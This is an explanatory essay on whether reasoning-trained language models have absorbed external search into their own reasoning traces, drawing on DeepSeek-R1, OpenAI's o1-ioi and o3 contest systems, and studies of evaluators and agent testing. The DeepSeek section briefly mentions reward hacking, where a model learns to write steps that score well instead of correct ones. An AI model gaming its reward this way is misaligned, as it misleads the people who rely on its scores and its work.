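D is a collection of problems x with known answers a. The model πθ, whose adjustable numbers are θ, writes a trace z and then an answer y. The reward r is 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over problems and attempts. The trace can contain anything, including mistakes, because it affects the reward only through the answer that follows.

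A made-up example shows why this favours recovering from errors. Suppose that a model picks a good first step 40% of the time, that a good first step always leads to the right answer, and that a bad one never does unless the model goes back. A model that never goes back succeeds 40% of the time. If it goes back after half of its bad first steps, and its second try is as good as its first, the success rate is

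> 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52

After a bad first step, going back succeeds 40% of the time and carrying on succeeds 0% of the time. Training makes tokens more likely when the attempts that contain them do better than the alternatives, so it makes going back more likely. If the model always went back after a bad first step, it would succeed 64% of the time overall. The bad first step also gets some credit whenever the model recovers from it, but attempts that start with it still do much worse than the rest, so on balance training makes that step less likely.

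Du and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify scoring only the final answer. If a separate model scored every step, it would mark down the wrong step, and the training would push the model away from the kind of trace in which it could learn trial and error. With a reward for the answer alone, a wrong step costs nothing as long as the model recovers. (Nothing in the formula discourages needless length either, which may help explain R1's habit of rechecking correct answers. Du and colleagues added a separate penalty for long responses.)

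They also explain why one long text could replace a search program. A planning algorithm chooses what to try next based on the steps explored so far and their evaluations. Both can be written as text, so the algorithm is a rule for producing the next piece of text from the text so far, and a language model can learn to approximate such a rule. The context length serves as the search budget, since a longer trace has room for more branches. This argument shows that a model could run something like a tree search in its trace, but not that training will produce a good one.

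### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search in training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a failed attempt to combine the two approaches by using a real tree search to find good traces for the model to learn from. The developers split answers into steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over them, guided by a trained value model that estimated how promising each partial answer was. They planned to train both models on the results and repeat, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. But text allows vastly more continuations than chess allows moves, and capping the number at each node left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also guided every step, and the developers could not make it accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving the main model.

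DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps. Steps were hard to define outside narrow domains, and it was hard to tell whether one was correct, since automatic labels were poor and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. Using a learned scorer also encourages reward hacking, in which the model learns to write steps that score well rather than correct ones. DeepSeek acknowledged that step scoring and tree search can both help at run time, so the evidence against them applies only to their use in training, and it comes from one company.

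*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* produced example searches by running Monte Carlo tree search on a single mathematics problem with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which completed each partial solution 128 times to estimate its value. One tree used up to 20 million tokens, which cost about $100, and the resulting trace backtracked excessively, even from steps that were almost certain to lead to the right answer. Schultz and colleagues avoided this expense in chess by getting their evaluations from a chess engine.

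### What the model can do before the reward arrives

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. If the model never goes back after a bad first step, answer-only training has no recoveries to reward, and going back never becomes more likely. The made-up example doesn't show this limitation.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. The researchers also checked the models' text for four behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed more of these before training, especially verification and backtracking.

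That alone is only a correlation, since the two models differ in many ways. So the researchers first trained Llama briefly on example traces that contained the behaviours, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen had, even when the example traces ended in wrong answers. Traces filled with meaningless placeholder text did not help. Llama seems to have lacked the habit of checking and backtracking, and correct solutions to imitate seem not to have been essential. The models were small and the task was Countdown, where checking and backtracking are unusually useful, so the result may not carry over to every kind of problem.

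A model can evidently imitate the style of a search more easily than it can benefit from one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* found that ordinary models admitted an error or expressed doubt in fewer than 0.5% of their solutions to mathematics problems. Prompting them to reflect and verify raised this to as much as 25.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, but accuracy did not consistently improve, and solutions with self-corrections were more likely to be wrong. Models probably correct themselves more on problems that are hard for them, which could explain why those solutions were wrong more often.

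Imitation also works poorly for teaching a model to correct its own mistakes. The same work describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a model learned to correct a fixed collection of wrong solutions. As training went on, it became better at correcting those and worse at correcting its own. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because any errors in the training traces are the current model's own. The work also describes an experiment by Gehring and colleagues in which models could revise their programs after seeing test results. Llama 3.1 70B solved about 27% of test problems both before and after training on example revisions, and 40% after reinforcement learning.

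It is less clear how much invention reinforcement learning adds. After reinforcement learning, Gandhi and Lee's Countdown model solved about 6 percentage points more of the held-out puzzles and made fewer arithmetic errors. It also solved up to 4% of a set of hard puzzles that none of the 12 search programs behind its training data had solved, compared with about 1% before. Lehnert and colleagues repeatedly retrained their Sokoban model on its own shortest successful searches, and its searches ended up 26.8% shorter on average than A-star's. Both models improved on the searches they had learned from, but the improvements look more like refinement than the discovery of a new method.

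R1-Zero is the cleanest demonstration of this in large models. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover it, DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no example traces and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. The result is strong evidence against the view in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, published earlier in the month R1-Zero came out, that such behaviour was unlikely to come from reinforcement learning alone. One reason given there was that models that had already had plenty of reinforcement learning didn't show the behaviour. But DeepSeek started from a large model already trained on a great deal of human text, some of it presumably by people changing their minds, so reinforcement learning may not have created the behaviour from scratch.

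The models that companies released also learned from example reasoning traces. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking before the main reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues likewise began with a small set of traces that included planning, reflection and the exploration of alternatives. A released model may therefore have learned to write "wait" and "let me check" partly from its developers' examples, not only from the reward.

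Recent work treats reasoning in language models as a family of behaviours rather than a single ability that appears by itself. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 300 papers and concluded that these behaviours depend on model size, task structure and the kind of supervision, among other things. This agrees with the contrast between Qwen and Llama, but it is a survey's overall judgement and does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of the reward.

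### Did o1 run a search program?

OpenAI said little about how o1 worked when it introduced the model in September 2024, and many people suspected that o1 ran a hidden search program. If it did, o1 would be a poor example of search moving into the trace, because the search would still run outside the trace, on OpenAI's servers.

Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, at first thought that o1 considered several next steps at a time and had a verifier choose among them. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in December 2024, he argued instead that o1 writes one long chain of thought. On this view, the only search happens during training, in the sense that reinforcement learning tries many behaviours and keeps those that earn reward.

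OpenAI had published a graph in which o1's accuracy rose with the amount of computing it used per question. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have produced such a graph without a search program whose computing it could adjust, by sampling many answers, grouping them by length and calculating the accuracy of each group. He had also seen related behaviour when his team trained its Tülu 3 model on outcome rewards for much longer than was useful. The model began to write things like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer.

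Neither argument shows what OpenAI did. The graph is compatible with both accounts, and Tülu 3 shows only that outcome rewards can produce such phrases. OpenAI's statements favor Lambert's account. The company said that, through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to refine its chain of thought and to try another approach when one wasn't working. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the team had been discussing how to add such abilities when the model began to develop them by itself. An announcement is partly marketing, but these statements are fairly specific, and the sample traces OpenAI released each read as one continuous text.

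The remaining disagreement was mostly about training. Lambert doubted that OpenAI used tree search in training, but he thought other language models probably judged some of the intermediate reasoning and suggested continuations where it had gone wrong. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* proposed that o1 had learned from written-out searches early in its training. The paper based this on the abrupt jumps in o1's traces, and explicitly did not claim that o1 used tree search at run time. One of Lambert's readers suggested a similar scheme, in which the developers run a search, join a rejected answer to a better one with a natural-sounding change of mind, and train the model on the result. A model trained this way would also write a single trace when in use, so its output would not show which account was right.

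Public evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, the use of a single trace at run time, and the training data remain unknown. R1 and Kimi k1.5 matter more to the redundancy explanation because their developers published the methods. Both models write one trace per answer without an external search program, and they learned to do so mainly from rewards for correct answers.

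## The view that trace search has replaced external search

Some developers of reasoning-trained models expect this training to make scaffolds unnecessary, including scaffolds that run a search. OpenAI's researchers have stated this view most openly and have published the main evidence for it.

### Models absorbing their scaffolds

Noam Brown, who worked on o1, argued for this view in a June 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that before reasoning models, engineers built complicated systems that called GPT-4o many times to produce reasoning behaviour. Reasoning models then handled the same questions without a scaffold, and he said that adding one "in many ways" made the results worse. Developers had since begun to build scaffolds around reasoning models too, and Brown expected better models to replace them. He called scaffolds,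 or "harnesses", "a crutch that eventually we're going to be able to move beyond".

Brown also said that "the ideal harness is no harness" when discussing Pokémon, a video game people were using to test models inside elaborate scaffolds. o3 did not get far without a scaffold, but Brown thought that was fine because the remedy was a better model. He did not object to tools, such as one that checks whether a chess move is legal, as long as the model decides when to use them. His position is therefore compatible with scaffolds that only supply information. It applies mainly to scaffolds that make the model's decisions for it, as external search does.

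Brown also disliked systems that let a model act, look at the result and then undo the action. A robot can't undo breaking something, so it should simulate an action before taking it. SWE-Search relies on undoing actions, but this is harmless in software repair because copies of the code are saved.

The general argument for this view comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which holds that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat hand-built ones. In an external search, someone has to choose by hand the step size, the number of candidates, the evaluator's prompt and, in SWE-Search, the constants in the selection formula. In a trace, all of these depend on how the model writes, so reinforcement learning can adjust them, and the model can vary them from problem to problem.

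That is a good argument against hand-tuned rules but a weaker one against search outside the model. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Brown himself quotes the passage in *RL for LLMs* (2026), a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course.

Yann Dubois, who helps lead post-training at OpenAI, takes a milder position in a 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He doubts that general-purpose scaffolds will last, but he thinks a scaffold for a specific field can help considerably now, for example by raising reliability from 80% to 85%, and that companies should build more of them. He said that if model development stopped today, better scaffolds, perhaps with some training inside them, could arguably make people feel the impact of artificial general intelligence in every field. Dubois was talking about scaffolds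 in general, including tools and connections to company data, so his comments are weak evidence about search. They do show that someone can expect models to absorb their scaffolds and still consider today's scaffolds very useful.

### The pipeline around o1-ioi

The main evidence is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares a model inside a hand-built search with a later model that mostly worked without one. The first system, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each problem has separately scored subtasks, and only the best submission on each subtask counts.

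OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems. The model could write and run C++ programs while it reasoned. Around it, the team built a search with five stages:

1. The scaffold splits each problem into its subtasks and samples 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model writes programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The scaffold produces 256 inputs per subtask and accepts an input if at least 75% of the checkers approve it.
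3. The scaffold runs the candidates on these inputs and puts programs with identical outputs in the same cluster. Correct programs must agree with each other, while wrong ones often fail in different ways.
4. A learned scoring function rates each candidate, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the contest's public example tests. A cluster's score is the average of its members' scores, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it.
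5. The scaffold submits the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. Once it has solved a subtask, it can discard candidates for broader subtasks that disagree with the solution.

The team tuned the penalty weights by simulating the submission process on problems from earlier years. The method is external search on a large scale, though it doesn't use a tree.

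OpenAI also simulated contests on CodeForces, a competition website that rates its participants:

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi without the pipeline | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full pipeline | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early checkpoint) | 2724 | 99.8th |

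The full pipeline added 407 points on CodeForces's Elo-type scale. A contestant rated that much higher than another should finish ahead about ten times in eleven. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests accounted for 285 of those points, and the rest of the pipeline for 122.

This counts against the strong form of the view, because o1-ioi was a reasoning-trained model. It could backtrack in its trace and test its own code, yet external search still helped it a lot. Some of its final programs must have failed even the public tests, or the simple filter would have changed nothing. The model evidently did not always check its answers, or did not always fix the errors it found.

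In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score was 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. The model had therefore written programs worth 362 points. The pipeline recovered only 57 of the 206 points that random selection missed, because its evaluator was the weak part, as in the Tree of Thoughts crosswords.

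### o3 without the pipeline

With o3, OpenAI dropped the clustering, the learned scoring function and the division into subtasks. An early checkpoint reached a CodeForces rating of 2724, 510 points above o1-ioi with its full pipeline. A later checkpoint scored 395.64 on the IOI 2024 problems, still with no more than 50 submissions per problem. Those problems date from after the model's training data, and the team searched the data to check that it didn't contain them.

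The study also shows o3 doing part of the pipeline's work. On problems where it was hard to tell whether a fast program was correct, o3 often wrote a second program that tried every possibility, which was too slow to submit but easy to get right. In the published example, o3 generated random strings of up to four letters, ran both programs on them, found no difference in their answers and reported that the tests had passed.

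The pipeline had also generated random inputs and compared the outputs of different programs, but o3's version has two advantages. It compares the fast program with one that is probably correct, whereas clustering can only show which answer is common. o3 also makes the comparison while it is still working, so it can respond to a mismatch by repairing the program instead of rejecting it. If o3 misreads the problem, both programs could still be wrong in the same way. According to OpenAI, this strategy emerged from reinforcement learning and nobody designed it. The team concluded that such techniques were a "more than adequate replacement" for the pipeline.

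This is very strong evidence that a model can take over work from its scaffold. It doesn't settle whether that made external search redundant, because o3 differed from o1-ioi in much more than its habit of checking, including having far more training. o3 scored 395.64 points, while o1-ioi got 362.14 with 10,000 submissions per problem, so o1-ioi would have scored lower even with perfect selection from its programs. o3 must have solved subtasks that o1-ioi never solved in thousands of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI used no specialised search for either model, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points. Given that improvement, o3 would probably have done much better in the contests even if it had not taken over the scaffold's work.

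The checking also depended on running code. Without that tool, a model could describe a brute-force program in its trace but would have to work out the output itself, step by step. o3 took over the decisions about what to test and when, but the results still came from a computer outside the model.

o3 also used external search on the IOI problems. OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, which roughly means those with the longest reasoning. This rule is far simpler than o1-ioi's and requires no knowledge of programming. OpenAI does not report a score for 50 of o3's solutions chosen at random, so it is unknown how much the rule improved o3's score.

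Most importantly, the team never ran the old pipeline on the new model:

| | Without the pipeline | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, CodeForces | 1807 | 2214 |
| o3, CodeForces | 2724 | not run |
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 156 (50 random programs) | 213 |
| o3, IOI 2024 | 395.64 (50 longest attempts of 1,024) | not run |

The search gain is the difference between the two columns, so it can't be calculated for o3, whose second column is empty. The results show that o3 beat o1-ioi without the pipeline. They are consistent with a search gain of zero for o3 and with one as large as o1-ioi's.

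### Lighter scaffolds in later contests

OpenAI's later contest systems had much less hand-built scaffolding. For the 2025 IOI, the company used several general-purpose reasoning models and a light scaffold that picked solutions using another model and a basic heuristic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), only five of the 330 human participants did better. Brown suggested that by the next year the model alone might outperform any scaffold the team could devise.

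At the International Collegiate Programming Contest, also in 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. Its first submission was correct on 11 of them, and the hardest took nine submissions. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, in a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, said the system had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". He also said that GPT-5 and an experimental model both generated solutions and that the experimental model selected which ones to submit, which is external search. His statement about the harness therefore seems to mean that the team built nothing specially for this contest.

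Brown's forecast could be tested in 2026, when an OpenAI system won an exhibition match against the human finalists of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model with a small harness to scale up computation at run time. The system took about three hours on one problem and longer on another.

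Over two years, the hand-written rules for judging programs largely disappeared and models took over much of the judging, but the scaffold remained. That doesn't prove the scaffold adds much, since a company that wants to win may keep anything that could help, and OpenAI has published no scores for these systems without it.

### The same guidance on different models

A better test applies one method to both reasoning-trained and ordinary models and compares the gains. *ORThought* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this for logistics problems, although its method is not a search. The task is to turn a written description, such as a delivery schedule and its restrictions, into a mathematical optimisation problem and a program that solves it.

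ORThought's first prompt leads the model through the steps an expert would follow. The model identifies the objective, then the quantities to decide, then the constraints, and writes these out formally before writing code. If the program crashes, a second prompt has the model diagnose and repair it, up to three times. ORThought doesn't generate alternative formulations or choose among them.

The researchers compared ORThought with a simple prompt on four benchmarks with 457 problems in all:

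| Model | Reasoning-trained | Gain from ORThought, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | no | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | about 3 |

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful comparison because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. The gain is three quarters smaller for R1 than for the other model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the guidance is largely redundant for models that already break problems down in their traces, and that R1 had less room to improve.

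Limited room for improvement probably can't explain R1's result on its own. V3 with ORThought scored more than 90% as high as R1 did with the simple prompt, so R1's score with that prompt must have been below about 79%. ORThought multiplied V3's odds of success by about 1.7, and the same factor would have raised R1's score by at least 7 points.

But GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, gained only 3.6 points. With V3's factor, a gain that small would require a starting score of about 91%, which is implausible when even o3 started below 83%. So something other than trace search or a simple ceiling made the guidance less useful to GPT-4.1 too. Perhaps strong models of either kind already identify the objective and constraints correctly, and ORThought can't fix their remaining failures. For instance, its repair step doesn't correct a program that runs without errors but contains the wrong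 constraint. This would also explain R1's result without giving its trace a special role.

Yang and colleagues tested one form of external search, self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. It didn't improve GPT-4.1-nano's score and lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 3.3 points. Because voting didn't help either of the two ordinary models on these problems, there was no search gain for reasoning training to remove. ORThought's results are about guidance, and extending them to search requires a further assumption.

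Results from mathematics count against this view. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a scaffold that has a model check and revise its proofs. The scaffold solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three reasoning-trained models. Choosing the best of 32 solutions gave accuracies of 31.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4% with Grok-4 and 38.1% with GPT-5. These models could presumably already check and revise in their traces, but a scaffold that made them do so again still improved their results greatly.

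The experiment used only six problems and included no ordinary models, so it can't show whether the gain had shrunk from an earlier level. It does contradict the claim that reasoning-trained models no longer benefit from outside checking. That benefit may since have disappeared on this contest. In July 2026 the investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores on that year's problems for four systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). It is unclear what scaffolds, if any, the systems used.

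### Brown's position in 2026

Brown has more recently given external search a larger role. In the abstract of his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he lists scaffolds and multi-agent systems, along with longer chains of thought, among the methods that improve performance when models get more computation at run time. In his Stanford slides, he says that o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's mathematical olympiad model for hours, while today's scaffolds work for days or weeks.

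Brown also notes in the slides that waiting time eventually becomes a bottleneck because a trace is sequential. Sampling many answers in parallel is faster, but Brown considers it a less efficient use of computation. He adds that the benefit of majority voting levels off before 100 samples.

In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a podcast interview from June, Brown applied the point about efficiency to benchmark scores. Anyone can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best answer and report a much higher score. Brown objects that such a system only looks better, and that its advantage disappears when systems are compared at equal computation. This differs from the claim that external search adds nothing, and is easier to defend. A search that raises the score by using five times the computation has a positive search gain, even if the computation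 would have been better used on a longer trace.

Brown's own best example of an unused ability in current models involves a method very close to Tree of Thoughts. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Other people then got the disproof out of GPT-5.5, a public model. Asking for it directly wasn't enough, so they had the model list possible approaches, told it to explore a promising one, and repeated this until it produced the disproof. Brown thought a general-purpose scaffold could do the same by having the model investigate every approach on its list, for somewhere between $1,000 and $100,000.

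That would be a large search gain for a recent reasoning-trained model, but Brown was describing what would probably happen, and the successful attempts came after OpenAI had announced the answer. People who know that a conjecture is false, and roughly how the disproof goes, are unusually good at evaluating which branches are promising. A scaffold without that knowledge would have to identify the promising branch itself or explore them all.

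Brown also expects each new model to cut the cost of such a result by a factor of 10 to 100. In his account, the next model makes the last one's scaffold unnecessary, and people can then build a new scaffold that takes the new model further. If absorption works this way, his statements from 2025 and 2026 are consistent, but the gain from search would not disappear permanently.

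## The view that other causes explain the smaller gains

GPT-4.1 gained little from ORThought even though it has no reasoning training, so outside guidance can become less useful to a model for reasons unrelated to its reasoning trace. External search may likewise help less because models take better first steps, because they correct most errors by running tests, because evaluators are too weak to help a strong model, or because models have adapted to the plain loops in which developers train them. More than one of these explanations could be true, and search in the trace could also contribute.

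### Better first steps

Recent models may gain less from external search simply because they choose better steps. External search helps a model recover from bad steps, so it helps less when the model makes fewer of them. In the Game of 24, most of GPT-4's chains of thought went wrong at the first equation. A model that nearly always picks a good first equation doesn't need to backtrack, either through an external program or in its own reasoning trace.

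Two studies of reasoning traces fit this view. *First Try Matters* (2025) split traces on mathematics problems at the model's first candidate answer. Across eight models, most of the later reflections confirmed that answer, and final accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the first candidate. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compared a model's final answer with the answer the same model gave after seeing only its first reasoning step, and found that the correctness of the two answers was correlated.

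Correlations between good first steps and correct final answers don't show that the first step decides the outcome, because easy problems produce both. The first candidate answer may itself be a product of search in the trace, since it can come after thousands of tokens of trial and error.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much of the shrinking gain from search could be explained by better first steps. Suppose each task depends on one step, which the model gets right with probability p. If the first try fails, the search makes one more independent try, and its evaluator is never wrong. The search then adds p × (1 − p) to the success rate, which falls from 24 points when p is 0.4 to 9 points when p is 0.9. But the share of failures that the search fixes is p, which rises from 40% to 90%.

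Better first steps alone would therefore make search look more effective on the remaining failures. For the share of those failures that search fixes to fall as well, they must be concentrated in tasks where every try fails, perhaps because the model lacks some knowledge or the task is defective. This is plausible, because an improving model solves the easier tasks first.

### Test runs and error messages

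A coding agent can often run its program instead of predicting whether it will work. In a plain loop, it edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. It can undo edits that were mistakes. This process needs no tree and no estimate of each branch's value, and an error message contains far more information than a score between 0 and 1. On this view, tree search adds little to coding agents because they already get better guidance from running their code.

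Coding agents commonly work this way. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 agents combine several kinds of loop, and that a cycle of generating, testing and repairing code recurs among them. Rombaut also cites a study of five agents by Ceka and colleagues, in which writing tests early correlated strongly with success.

However, agents could already run programs in 2024, so feedback can explain a shrinking gain only if models have become better at using it. Gehring and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Llama to make better use of test results, which suggests that models can improve in this way. This explanation then overlaps with trace search, because an agent that reads an error and abandons its approach is backtracking, even though it found the mistake by running code rather than by thinking.

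*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined one part of this process, the tests that agents write for themselves. It used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and mini-SWE-agent, which leaves decisions about testing to the model. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%.

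The researchers then changed the prompts to tell GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per task. They told two other models, which usually wrote tests, not to write them.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which the agent started or stopped writing tests as instructed | Solved before | Solved after | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) |
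| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 74.2% | 73.2% | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 68.0% | 63.4% | 60.8% | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 74.6% | 60.0% | 58.2% | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) |

None of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write tests.

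This weakens the claim that self-checking drives success, at least where self-checking means writing new tests. It also poses a problem for the trace-search view, because o3's tendency to write its own brute-force checks was the best example of a model doing what a scaffold had done. Those checks may matter more in programming contests, where problems come with only a few public tests, than in a project with an existing test suite.

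But the study didn't remove feedback, because agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's own tests or short checks from the command line. Both models told to stop writing test files also solved slightly fewer tasks, and the interval for Kimi K2 Thinking includes a loss of 6.4 points, which is larger than the average gain from SWE-Search. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and some of the original runs used a different version of the scaffold.

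Agents often seem to use the test files they write to learn how the code behaves. In files from the five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, more statements printed a value than checked one. Agents also ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.45 times on average) than on tasks they solved (4.82 times), presumably because hard tasks take more attempts. So a simple correlation between testing and success can make testing look more or less useful than it is.

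Rombaut suggests that tests built into the scaffold's control loop may matter more than tests the model chooses to write. Researchers could check the broader explanation by stopping the agent from running any code and seeing whether the gain from search grows.

### Evaluators that models have outgrown

Classical search algorithms can offer guarantees if their evaluators meet certain conditions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that A-star finds the shortest route if its estimate of the remaining distance never exceeds the true distance. A language model's rating of a half-finished program doesn't meet any condition of this kind, and a search that relies on it can do worse than no search.

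Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate an evaluator, or "discriminator", has to be. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries, as well as short Python programs that solve arithmetic word problems, and compared three ways of using the discriminator:

- Re-ranking samples several complete programs and keeps the one with the highest score.
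- Iterative correction has the model revise its program repeatedly, guided by the scores.
- Tree search builds the program one piece at a time. It completes each partial program in order to score it, and extends the partial program with the highest score.

The researchers simulated a discriminator so that they could control its accuracy. It returned the true score s, calculated from the correct answer, with probability τ, and otherwise returned 1 − s. When τ was 0.8 or less, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 0.9, its performance rose sharply and it began to beat them. The researchers concluded that tree search needs a discriminator that is at least 90% accurate to improve much on re-ranking.

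Tree search needs such accuracy partly because, in this version, a step's score is the highest score of any completed program that follows from it. If a step has five completions, all wrong, and the discriminator errs independently on 10% of programs, the chance that at least one completion gets a falsely high score is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With an error rate of 20%, it is 67%. Re-ranking takes this risk once, when it chooses among finished programs, but tree search takes it at every step. Once a bad partial program has a high score, the search hardly explores anything else.

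Real discriminators were often too weak. On Spider, a collection of questions about databases, CodeLlama-13B solved 62.3% of the questions when it simply wrote the most likely query.

| Discriminator | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned to judge queries | 61.5% | 56.0% |
| The same approach, with information from running the query | 70.3% | 67.5% |
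| Perfect discriminator | 71.0% | 76.2% |

When the discriminator saw only the query's text, both methods did worse than CodeLlama-13B without search. Tree search was also 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. Running the queries helped greatly because the discriminator could then reject any that crashed and look at the results of the rest. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy at judging whether a query was correct from 67% to 90%.

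With the best discriminator, iterative correction failed on 37 Spider questions that re-ranking got right. In 15 of those cases, it had already found the correct query but then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

Weak evaluators explain why search disappoints, but not by themselves why its gain shrinks. The gain might shrink because models improve while the evaluator doesn't, as another invented example shows. In it, a task takes five steps, and one wrong step ruins it. The older model's first choice is right 85% of the time at each step, so without search it succeeds on 0.85⁵, or 44%, of tasks. A scaffold has the model propose several different options at each step, and its evaluator picks a right one 90% of the time, which raises the success rate to 59%. If a newer model's first choice is right 95% of the time, it succeeds on 77% of tasks without search, and the same search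 lowers this to 59%. The evaluator is as good as before, but its picks are now right less often than the model's first choices.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in real models. The study used 15 models both to write solutions and to judge them. As the solution writers got stronger, the judges caught a much smaller share of their wrong answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering out the answers it rejected shrank the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B by 75.7%. The stronger model therefore gained less from the same judge. Neither Gemma model has reasoning training, so search in reasoning traces can't explain its smaller gain.

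A scaffold can also use a newer model as the evaluator, which should offset some of this loss. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve more problems are generally better judges, though the relationship was clearest on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems a better judge made little difference, and on hard ones improvement helped only after judges reached a certain level of ability.

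A search can waste a larger token budget because of how it allocates its effort, even if its evaluator isn't bad. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) tested an AlphaZero-style search on grade-school mathematics and the Game of 24. As the token budget grew, accuracy on the mathematics problems levelled off and then fell, and accuracy on the Game of 24 declined similarly. ReSCALE, a version that samples candidates and divides the budget among them differently, kept improving on the mathematics problems.

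### Training in a plain loop

Developers train reasoning models to continue their own text, and presumably train many coding agents in a simple loop of actions and results. A tree search puts such a model in unfamiliar situations by interrupting it after a step, restarting it from another branch or adding comments from a separate evaluator. This might make the model perform worse even if the search makes good decisions.

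In a small experiment, *HyPER* (2026) tested a reasoning-trained Qwen3 model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, using comparable computation for each method. Voting among complete reasoning traces scored 83.3%. Four versions of step-by-step tree search scored 73.3%, 73.3%, 80.0% and 83.3%. *HyPER* suggests that external tree search disrupts the model's own reasoning.

The contest has 30 problems, and the largest difference is three problems. One of the two lowest-scoring searches used a trained reward model, so a weak evaluator could also explain its result. Voting is also a flat form of external search, so the experiment compares kinds of search and doesn't measure what search adds to a single trace.

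TreeFlex provides some evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity, because its developers trained the model inside the tree. It outperformed a plain loop on research questions, and whatever the reason, this shows that a model can learn to work well in such a structure. If unfamiliarity is the main cause of the shrinking gains, developers could reverse the trend by including search in training.

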